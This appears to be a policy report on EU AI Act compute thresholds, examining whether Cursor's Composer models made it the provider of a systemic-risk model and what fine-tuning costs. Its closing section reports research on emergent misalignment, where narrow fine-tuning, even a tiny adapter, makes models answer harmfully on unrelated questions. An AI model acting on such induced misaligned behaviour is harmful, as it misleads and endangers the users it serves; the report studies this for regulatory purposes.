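Cursor had enough hardware to do this much training in the time available. Moonshot published its report on K2.5 on 2 February, 45 days before Cursor launched Composer 2. Using 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 45 days requires an average of 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Cassano says Cursor has tens of thousands of chips, and the company trained Composer 2 on Nvidia B300s. If it used 20,000 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, they needed to run at only 9 per cent of that peak. Even if Cursor trained Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 entirely separately, fitting both into the 105 days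 between Moonshot's report and Composer 2.5's launch on 18 May would have required about 11 per cent.

The amount of text is harder to accept. At 8P per token, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning comes to about 130 trillion tokens of rollouts, more than four times as much as Moonshot trained K2.5 on. Cursor's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at that length each token takes several times more compute because of attention, so the real number could be much lower, though still in the tens of trillions. It is therefore worth checking how much the conclusion depends on taking Cursor's percentages at face value.

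### How far off could the shares be?

Cursor's caption doesn't give a unit for "compute", which could mean FLOP, hours of chip time or money. The two equal bars for Moonshot's models suggest FLOP. Moonshot published the parameter and token counts for K2 and K2.5, and by the 6PD formula each training run took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so anyone calculating from those counts would draw bars of the same length. To compare chip time or money, Cursor would have needed to know how much of either Moonshot used for training.

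Even if the shares are of chip-hours, Cursor's compute for Composer 2.5 would still be more than twice the one-third line. Within the utilisation ranges that Denain and Wu assume, the worst case for Cursor's share is 35 per cent utilisation for all of Moonshot's work and 5 per cent for all of Cursor's. An hour of Cursor's chip time would then contain a seventh as many operations as an hour of Moonshot's. Cursor's compute would drop to 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would be just above 10^25 FLOP.

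This worst case is too pessimistic because it assumes Cursor's continued pretraining was as inefficient as reinforcement learning. It also assumes that both companies' chips were equally fast. If Moonshot used an older generation than the B300, Cursor's chips performed more operations per hour than Moonshot's.

If the shares are of money spent, the estimate also depends on chip prices. Denain and Wu assume chips cost between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. If Cursor paid twice as much per hour as Moonshot, on top of the worst case for utilisation, Composer 2.5 would be slightly above the one-third line and below 10^25.

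It is also uncertain whether rollouts count, because the Commission's narrow definition of training compute may leave them out. Cassano says that with efficient software, generating rollouts should take a third as many chips as training on them, or a quarter of the combined compute. At that ratio, if all of Cursor's compute went into reinforcement learning and no rollouts counted, three quarters of it would still count. For the exclusion to put Composer 2.5 under the one-third line, the model would have had to process more than 48 tokens in rollouts for each token it trained on, even if Cursor had done no continued pretraining. Rollouts should count toward the 10^25 threshold in any case, because that threshold uses the cumulative count.

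| Reading of Cursor's shares | Composer 2: multiple of the one-third line | Composer 2: total (FLOP) | Composer 2.5: multiple of the one-third line | Composer 2.5: total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP, all counted | 9 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 17 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| FLOP, rollouts excluded from the narrow count | 7 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 13 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours, worst case for utilisation | 1.3 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 2.4 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
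| Money, worst case for utilisation and price | 0.6 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 8.4 × 10^24 |

Composer 2.5 passes the one-third line if 6 per cent of Cursor's claimed compute counts, and passes 10^25 if 12 per cent does. For Composer 2, the figures are 11 and 22 per cent.

Cursor's 85 per cent may include its experiments, which the Commission lets companies leave out. Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for only a minority of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development. If only a fifth of the 85 per cent went into training the released model, Composer 2.5 would have used 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP on top of the base, which is still past both lines. Composer 2 would be past the first but just short of the second.

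So both models very likely met the one-third criterion, and both likely exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The case is clearly stronger for Composer 2.5.

### Is a coding model general-purpose?

The AI Act's duties apply to Cursor only if Composer is a general-purpose AI model. Composer meets the Commission's indicative test because it generates text and was trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP. But the law firm Weil points out that a model limited to a narrow function is not general-purpose, however much compute it used.

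Cursor could cite its own statements in support of that argument. According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 was trained only on code and would not help with taxes or write poems. Cassano says the company cares only about software engineering inside Cursor and wants all of the model's capacity to be used for it.

The evidence about the model itself points the other way. Cassano also says the continued pretraining included web data. K2.5 had been trained on about 30 trillion tokens of general text and images before Cursor began training it, and fine-tuned models usually keep most of their earlier abilities. Software engineering is also a broad activity. Cursor's report lists answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs among the things Composer does, and notes that developers increasingly hand data analysis to agents. Cursor advertises a score of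 69.3 per cent for Composer 2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which its own researchers criticise for including abstract puzzles, such as computing chess moves, that have little to do with ordinary programming.

A regulator could quickly test Sanger's claim by asking Composer to write a poem. If the poem is passable, the claim was marketing. Composer probably counts as general-purpose, but a company that deliberately trained away a model's other abilities would have a serious case that its model doesn't.

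### Who is the provider?

Moonshot made Composer's base model, Cursor trained it further, and Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, generated the rollouts. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot says that Cursor uses K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform under an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor is almost certainly the provider, since it designed the training, ran the updates with its own software and sells the result as Composer. Even if Fireworks had done all the training under contract, Cursor would still be the provider, because the Act also covers a company that has a model developed for it. Renting chips or a platform does not pass the responsibility to their owner.

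Moonshot's permission doesn't make Moonshot responsible either. Cursor was not acting on Moonshot's behalf but making its own product under a licence.

Composer would probably also meet the broader test of a significant change to the model, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the core of the Commission's guidance. Cursor changed the model most on the work it cared about. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software tasks, the score rose only from 65.1 to 73.7 in Cursor's own testing, and Moonshot reports 73.0 for K2.5, which would leave almost no gain.

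### Does Composer count as a systemic-risk model?

K2.5 took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the Commission's rule for people who modify systemic-risk models doesn't cover Cursor. The duties arise instead because Cursor, once it is the provider of a general-purpose model, is subject to the same presumption at 10^25 FLOP as any other provider. Excluding Moonshot's compute would not change this, because Cursor's own 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP are each over the threshold.

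Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer is well behind the most advanced models. That would be awkward to argue, because Cursor describes Composer 2.5 as offering frontier-level coding, and its published scores put the model within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on two of three coding tests. A better argument would be that Composer matches those models only at coding, and that high-impact capabilities, as the Act uses the term, require more than being good at one kind of work.

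Both models appeared after 2 August 2025, so there was no grace period, and the duties applied from the day Cursor first offered them in the EU. Cursor would also have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of Composer 2's total compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or sooner if it could foresee this. By Cursor's own figures, the total passed that threshold when Cursor had done less than a quarter of its own training.

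This conclusion is inferred from published rules and a company's rounded percentages. Only the Commission or a court can decide that Cursor is the provider of a systemic-risk model, and either could disagree, particularly about whether the model is general enough to qualify. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission regards compute as an imperfect proxy and may change its approach. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2.5 doesn't mention the AI Act, but Cursor could have notified the Commission without announcing it, since companies send notifications through a secure platform.

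The threshold may also change. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments had pressed the Commission to update it but had not received a commitment. If the threshold rose to 10^26, Composer 2.5 would be an ordinary general-purpose model, but Cursor would still be its provider.

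### Other candidates

Composer 1.5, released before Composer 2, may have been the first in the series to meet the one-third criterion. Cursor has said that its additional training took more compute than the base model's pretraining, an amount at least three times what the criterion requires. How close Composer 1.5's total compute came to 10^25 FLOP depends on the base model. If the additional training doubled the total, the base model must have taken about 5 × 10^24 FLOP or more for the total to reach 10^25.

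Going from K2 to K2.5 doubled the compute, so Moonshot's work on K2.5 would have qualified too if someone else had done it. Because Moonshot was the original provider, the work was part of its own model's lifecycle.

The table sets these against the largest fine-tunes by outside companies from earlier in the report's examples.

| Fine-tune | Added compute (FLOP) | Share of the base's compute | Over a third? | Total above 10^25? |
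|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 570% | Very likely | Likely |
| Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 300% | Very likely | Likely |
| Composer 1.5 | Not known | Over 100% | Yes, by Cursor's statement | Not known |
| Kimi K2.5, by Moonshot | 3.0 × 10^24 | 100% | Criterion does not apply | No |
| INTELLECT-3 | At most 2.0 × 10^23 | Depends on the base's token count | Only if the base saw under about 8 trillion tokens | No, unless the base was already close |
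| Hermes 4, 405 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.37% | No | Yes, because of the base |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | At most 1.0 × 10^23 | Under 0.3% | No | Yes, because of the base |
| Bielik 11B v3 | 3.7 to 7.3 × 10^22 | Depends on Mistral 7B's token count | Possibly | No |

Composer's fine-tuning used about a hundred times as much compute as the others. Unlike the other modifiers, Cursor also did most of the training for its models.

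More companies can now attempt something similar. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, rebuilt parts of its software to train all of Kimi K3's nearly 3 trillion parameters. The company offers the same service to customers. If K3's pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a customer could bring the total to 10^25 FLOP with about 360 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, at 8P FLOP per token. That is about 17 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated. The reinforcement learning would need almost 4 trillion tokens to use a third as much compute as K3's pretraining.

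### Cursor stops fine-tuning other companies' models

Cassano said in the interview about Composer 2 that he hoped the next versions would start from Cursor's own model. The company began with fine-tuning because it was the fastest way to give customers something useful, and intended to work back towards pretraining.

In May 2026 Cursor announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. In June Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the model had 1.5 trillion parameters, had trained on more than 100,000 chips and was not limited to coding, according to *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. If each chip ran at 30 per cent of a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, 100,000 chips would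 take about two months to perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which roughly fits the time since the two companies had become partners in April.

In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The timing suggests that this is the model Truell described. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6. Cursor (2026) presents Grok 4.6 as an early result of the merger.

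The one-third criterion doesn't apply to a model trained from scratch, because whoever trains it is the original provider. At 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the model would also be at four times the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Composer 2.5 stayed below that threshold. Cursor's own training for it used about a third of 10^26 FLOP, and the higher outside estimate is two thirds.

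## What would it cost to cross each line?

Cursor trained Composer on a fleet of tens of thousands of chips. A company without such a fleet can rent chips by the hour. At late-2026 prices, renting enough chip time to reach the lowest EU threshold, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, costs about $69,000. Reaching the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold costs about $21 million, and reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in US state laws costs about $210 million.

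Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money like this:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost of crossing a line is the number of chip-hours needed multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, but the chip reaches that speed only when half the parameters are zero and it can skip those multiplications. In ordinary training, the most it can reach is 989 trillion. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 completes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

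The table uses an H100 price of $2.95 an hour, which EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives for late November. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53. At those two prices, 10^25 FLOP would cost $19 million and $25 million.

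| Line (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^22 (EU fallback, ordinary base) | 23,000 | $69,000 | 11 | 4 months |
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose model) | 70,000 | $210,000 | 33 | 1 year |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (EU fallback, systemic-risk base) | 2.3 million | $6.9 million | 1,100 | 33 years |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 7.0 million | $21 million | 3,300 | 100 years |
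| 10^26 (US state laws) | 70 million | $210 million | 33,000 | 1,000 years |

A server with eight H100s rents for $17,000 a month and does about 8 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. Running continuously, it would pass the lowest line in its fifth month and take a century to reach 10^25 FLOP.

These sums cover chip time for the training itself and leave out staff, data and failed runs. They also depend heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so 10^25 FLOP would cost between $12 million and $56 million. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for the same compute implies about $1 per H100-hour at 40 per cent utilisation. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year H100 contracts typically cost between $1.90 and $3.10 an hour that year, so their estimate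 was probably too low even when it was published.

The $21 million is also the cost of doing all 10^25 FLOP oneself. Because the EU's total includes the base model's training, someone who starts from a large base pays only for the remaining compute. If Kimi K3's pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, taking it to 10^25 would cost about $620,000. Under California's law, the base model's training probably doesn't count toward making someone who fine-tunes it a frontier developer.

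### Newer chips and reinforcement learning

Nvidia lists its B200 at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, more than twice the speed of the H100, so 10^25 FLOP takes 3.1 million hours instead of 7.0 million. Whether that saves money depends on which rental price is right. SemiAnalysis had the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that spot rents rose 28 per cent between May and November, which would bring SemiAnalysis's price to roughly $4.70. EconoTimes gives $9.52 for late November.

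A FLOP on a B200 costs 30 per cent less than on an H100 if the B200's price is $4.70, and 42 per cent more if it is $9.52. The lower price seems more likely, because EconoTimes calls its prices "implied" without explaining the method, and its B200 figure is hard to reconcile with the other two sources. All the sources roughly agree on the H100's price.

Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, was still ramping up to full production in 2026. At its preliminary specification of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits, it would cut the time needed for 10^25 FLOP to 1.7 million chip-hours. It would be cheaper than an H100 at $2.95 an hour only if it rented for less than about $12 an hour.

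Reinforcement learning costs much more per FLOP because the chips are idle for much of the time. At 10 per cent utilisation, every cost figure for the H100 quadruples.

| Line (FLOP) | H100 at 40% | B200 at 40%, at $4.70 and $9.52 | H100 at 10% (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^22 | $69,000 | $48,000 to $98,000 | $280,000 |
| 10^23 | $210,000 | $150,000 to $290,000 | $830,000 |
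| 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.9 million | $4.8 to $9.8 million | $28 million |
| 10^25 | $21 million | $15 to $29 million | $83 million |
| 10^26 | $210 million | $150 to $290 million | $830 million |

Even 10 per cent may be too high, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero run seems to have reached only 3 to 6 per cent. So if two companies each spent $21 million on training, one on continued pretraining and the other on reinforcement learning, the first would reach 10^25 FLOP and the second would reach a quarter of that or less.

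Lower precision, by contrast, reduces the cost of crossing a line. The Commission counts an operation on 4-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, and new chips have improved most at low-precision formats. Rubin's listed speed for 4-bit training is almost nine times its 16-bit speed. If a company could do all its training in 4 bits and still reach 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would take about 200,000 Rubin-hours. Few could do that today, because parts of the calculation usually need higher precision, but a developer that moves even partly to 4 bits gets more FLOP for its money.

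### A third of a real base model

For most modifiers in the EU, the line is a third of the compute used to train the base model they are modifying. Here is the cost of reaching it for a small, a mid-sized and a trillion-parameter open-weight model, using H100s at $2.95 per GPU-hour.

| Base model | A third (FLOP) | H100-hours at 40% | Cost at 40% | Cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 × 10^23 | 170,000 | $500,000 | $2.0 million |
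| Apertus 70B | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.6 million | $4.7 million | $19 million |
| Kimi K2 | 9.9 × 10^23 | 700,000 | $2.1 million | $8.2 million |

Kimi K2 has about fifteen times as many parameters as Apertus, but reaching its line would cost less than half as much. This is because K2 has less than half as many active parameters, and the two developers trained on similar amounts of text. A model's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to the cost of becoming its provider.

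The cheapest known bases cost less still: a third of Gaperon-8B's pretraining comes to about $130,000.

Memory is another practical obstacle, which the cost per FLOP doesn't reflect. Full training takes about 14 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, Llama 3.1 8B fits easily on one server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s, which would take 2.4 years to reach the model's line. Apertus doesn't fit on that server, and K2 needs at least 182 H100s. Those 182 would reach a third of K2's compute in a little over five months, so any company with enough chips to train K2 in full could reach the line within months.

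A company modifying a model can spend far more before crossing the line if it can estimate the base model's training compute. With Kimi K2.5, it can spend about $4.1 million on further pretraining before it reaches a third of that compute. If Moonshot had published nothing and the company could make no estimate, it would reach the fallback threshold after spending $69,000.

### Who can reach which line?

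Published compute budgets are rare, so most of the budgets below are assumptions. The exceptions come from Denain and Wu, who used stock-market filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and their own organisation's earlier estimate for OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development in a year, including about $32 million (23 per cent) on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, including about $27 million (12 per cent) on final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, including roughly $480 million on final runs.

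| Actor | Chip budget | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $1,000 | 4.8 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| University group | Eight H100s for a year | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Start-up | $2 million | 9.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Large product company, at about MiniMax's or Z.ai's level | $30 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| State programme | $100 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
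| OpenAI's final runs in 2024, at today's prices | $480 million | 2.3 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^25 |

A hobbyist falls short of the lowest line by a factor of about 70. Owning a good graphics card doesn't help much, since an RTX 5090 at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 13 years to reach that line.

The university group can pass the lowest fallback and a third of Gaperon-8B's training compute, but only by spending most of a year on one training run, using a server that others in the department presumably want to use. If it does reinforcement learning instead, it falls short of both. Buying the chips alone would cost around $208,000 at the 2025 price Epoch AI uses, about the same as a year's rent, so a group that already owns a server might pass both lines without anyone having to approve a large expense.

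Spending $2 million on chip time is a serious commitment for a start-up, but an ordinary one if its product is a model. That buys four times the compute needed to reach the line for Llama 3.1 8B, and just under the amount needed for Kimi K2. These start-ups are the group whose business decisions the one-third criterion can affect, because whether they cross the line depends on which base model they pick.

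Passing 10^25 FLOP would cost most of what a company like MiniMax or Z.ai spends on final training runs in a year, and that estimate holds only for pretraining-style work. By the same arithmetic, the training that Cursor added for Composer 2.5 would cost between $70 million and $280 million on rented H100s, depending on how much of it was reinforcement learning.

A state programme could afford to cross every EU line. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus with 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million at these rates. But even $100 million wouldn't buy 10^26 FLOP. The amount OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 would buy that much at today's prices, but not if all of it went on reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation.

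Getting a useful model across a line costs more than any of these figures, because a company has to find out what works before it commits to a long run. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, total spending on research compute was four to ten times spending on final runs. The Commission doesn't count experiments, so $21 million of countable training could come with $90 million to $220 million of research spending. A company that copies a published recipe should be able to skip much of this research. MiniMax's figures fit that idea but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

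Even a developer with enough money may not be able to get the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand GPU capacity of every type as sold out in early 2026. A start-up might still have found 11 H100s, but to get 3,300 for three months it would have needed to sign a contract well in advance.

### Which way are the costs moving?

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. If rental prices for the same performance fell at that rate, the cost of reaching a fixed threshold would fall tenfold in just under six years, and 10^26 FLOP would cost about $21 million in late 2032. Given Epoch AI's range of uncertainty, the tenfold drop would take between four and a half and seven and a half years.

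The trend has been uneven. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Epoch AI's measure also counts speed at short number formats. Nvidia lists the same 16-bit speed for the B200 and its successor, the B300, and the B300's 50 per cent speed gain applies only at 4 bits. Someone fine-tuning in 16 bits therefore gains less from new hardware than the 49 per cent average implies.

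Rents have not followed purchase prices lately. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed near that level until March 2026. One-year contracts rose by almost 40 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. For the B200, TMTPost reports that rents on 24-month contracts rose half as much as spot rents between May and November, which may mean that customers expect the shortage to ease. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in November. These figures are a poor basis for predicting next year's rent, but rents seem unlikely to stay at their current level for five or ten years while the hardware improves.

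Post-training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved, so almost all of the growth has come from higher spending. The Hermes series used at least eighteen times more compute for supervised fine-tuning in about a year, and both OpenAI and xAI increased reinforcement learning compute roughly tenfold from one model to the next. A small team can't sustain this growth for long. Another eighteenfold increase would take the largest Hermes run to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of about $5 million, and a second would raise the cost to over $90 million.

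The one-third line also moves, because new base models are getting bigger. At today's rental prices, a third of Kimi K2's training compute costs $2.1 million, a third of K2.5's costs $4.1 million, and a third of K3's would cost about $6.7 million if Moonshot trained it on as much text as K2. That would be a threefold rise in about a year, twice as fast as chips improved. Some new bases are smaller. For the Korean A.X K2, also from 2026, reaching the line costs about $1.2 million. But for a modifier who always moves to the newest Kimi model, the same budget has covered a shrinking share of the compute needed to reach the line.

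Crossing the line gets cheaper every year for a modifier who stays with an old base model such as K2, because the model's training compute is fixed. If Epoch AI's trend continues, crossing K2's line would cost about $1 million by the middle of 2028.

Cheaper computation will affect the fallback line of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP most, because that line doesn't rise with the base model's training compute. On the same trend, crossing it would cost $7,000 in late 2032, which a determined hobbyist could afford. The hobbyist would still lack enough text, since crossing the line with a model that has 32 billion active parameters would take 170 billion tokens, and good text in a narrow field doesn't get cheaper when chips do.

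## Can a cheap fine-tune change a model enough to matter?

A fine-tune that uses little compute can change a model enough to matter. Half an hour of training on 1,000 examples nearly doubled one model's score on a competition mathematics test. Researchers have also made models misbehave across many subjects by training a tiny adapter on one narrow task.

The European Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the base model's compute to change the model significantly. That is very likely right, because hardly anyone would pay for so much training and accept much the same model. But the one-third criterion also treats smaller modifications as insignificant. This second assumption is much weaker, and it exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model from a provider's duties.

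### Big gains from small datasets

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned their s1 model with less than 0.003 per cent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Its score on a maths competition test rose from 27 to 50 per cent, but the test has only 30 problems, so the model solved 15 instead of 8. Scores also rose on two larger tests, from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent on 500 other maths problems and from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent on 198 doctoral-level science questions.

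The choice of examples mattered more than the amount of computation. The team also trained models on 1,000 problems picked at random, the 1,000 with the longest solutions, and 1,000 picked only for variety. These models scored about 30 per cent lower on the competition test, on average. The worked solutions came from a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, and an automatic grader judged only 54 per cent of them correct. So s1 probably learned to reason at length and check its work more than it learned any particular mathematics.

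*DeepSeek-R1* describes the same approach on a larger scale. DeepSeek generated 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned smaller open models on them, without reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored 72.6 per cent on the same competition test. A Qwen model of the same size scored only 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the R1 examples scored 55.5 per cent, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent.

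If those examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on each one three times, the fine-tune used 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 2.4 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain such a model on a trillion tokens, and most models of that size are pretrained on far more text.

In both projects the ability came from a stronger teacher, whose training compute doesn't count towards the fine-tune's total.

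### Gains measured as training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare gains like these by how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the new technique. If a model trained with C FLOP does as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ FLOP does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

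One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the pretraining compute. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the fine-tuning improved its results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

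Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Some needed no training. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the models behind the estimates are now old. Each gain also applies only to certain tasks. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests, whereas five times the pretraining compute would improve a model at almost everything.

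A modifier who met the one-third criterion by using a third of the base model's compute to train on more of the same kind of text would get a gain of about 1.3 on this scale. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, that cuts prediction error by about 1.4 per cent. Both large and small fine-tunes usually have a much larger effect because they use different data or a different method.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

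A defender of the criterion could argue that a small fine-tune only brings out what the base model could already do, so a proper assessment of the base model would cover most of the risk.

Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

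The team read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its success. Distilled models, by contrast, could often solve problems that their base model couldn't.

A later experiment supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training but solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training could add some reasoning ability, but the gains were modest.

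The evidence for new abilities comes mostly from tasks with steps that depend on one another. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81.

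That is weak evidence on its own. Training changed the result on six questions, five of them for the better, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger evidence. A version that learned from expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved only 73 test questions. It and the version trained by reinforcement learning differed on ten questions, and the reinforcement learning version solved nine of them, a split that chance would rarely produce.

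*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a cleaner test, using puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C from the training set, along with longer variants. The base model could write such formulas but almost never did for the puzzles that needed them, even with far more attempts than the training allowed. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to use these formulas after reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles.

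These findings are compatible, because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only in models that had already mastered the component skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) adds that the model must also occasionally produce a complete solution during training, or it gets no reward to learn from. Some small models in that study could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve until they had a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions.

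The line between the two kinds of gain is also somewhat blurry. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving the individual steps can itself create a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 95 per cent, the model will finish more than a third of the time. The base model could technically already do the task, but too rarely to be useful.

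Supervised fine-tuning can also add facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports on a model that was fine-tuned to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The model learned all the pairs it had shown some knowledge of beforehand, and 60 per cent of the others.

So the defence of the criterion is partly right. If a base model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, its developer can discover that before release with enough testing. But the developer can't discover what a modifier will later distil from a stronger model, and distillation has produced the largest gains from low-compute fine-tuning.

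### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

The Commission's broader test covers a significant change in systemic risk as well as in capabilities, and a model can become riskier without becoming more capable.

The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models then gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions it had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had evidently learned from the code's apparent purpose as well as its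 content.

Other teams have reproduced the effect in models of different families and sizes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest that LoRA allows, is enough to produce it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 parameters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and lowered the model's score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

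Researchers still dispute why this happens. The persona study suggests that the fine-tune strengthens a character the base model had already learned to imitate. Its researchers found a pattern of internal activity common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the misaligned share from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the share to as much as 45.4 per cent. If they are right, a small fine-tune can have a large effect because the model has already learned most of the behaviour.

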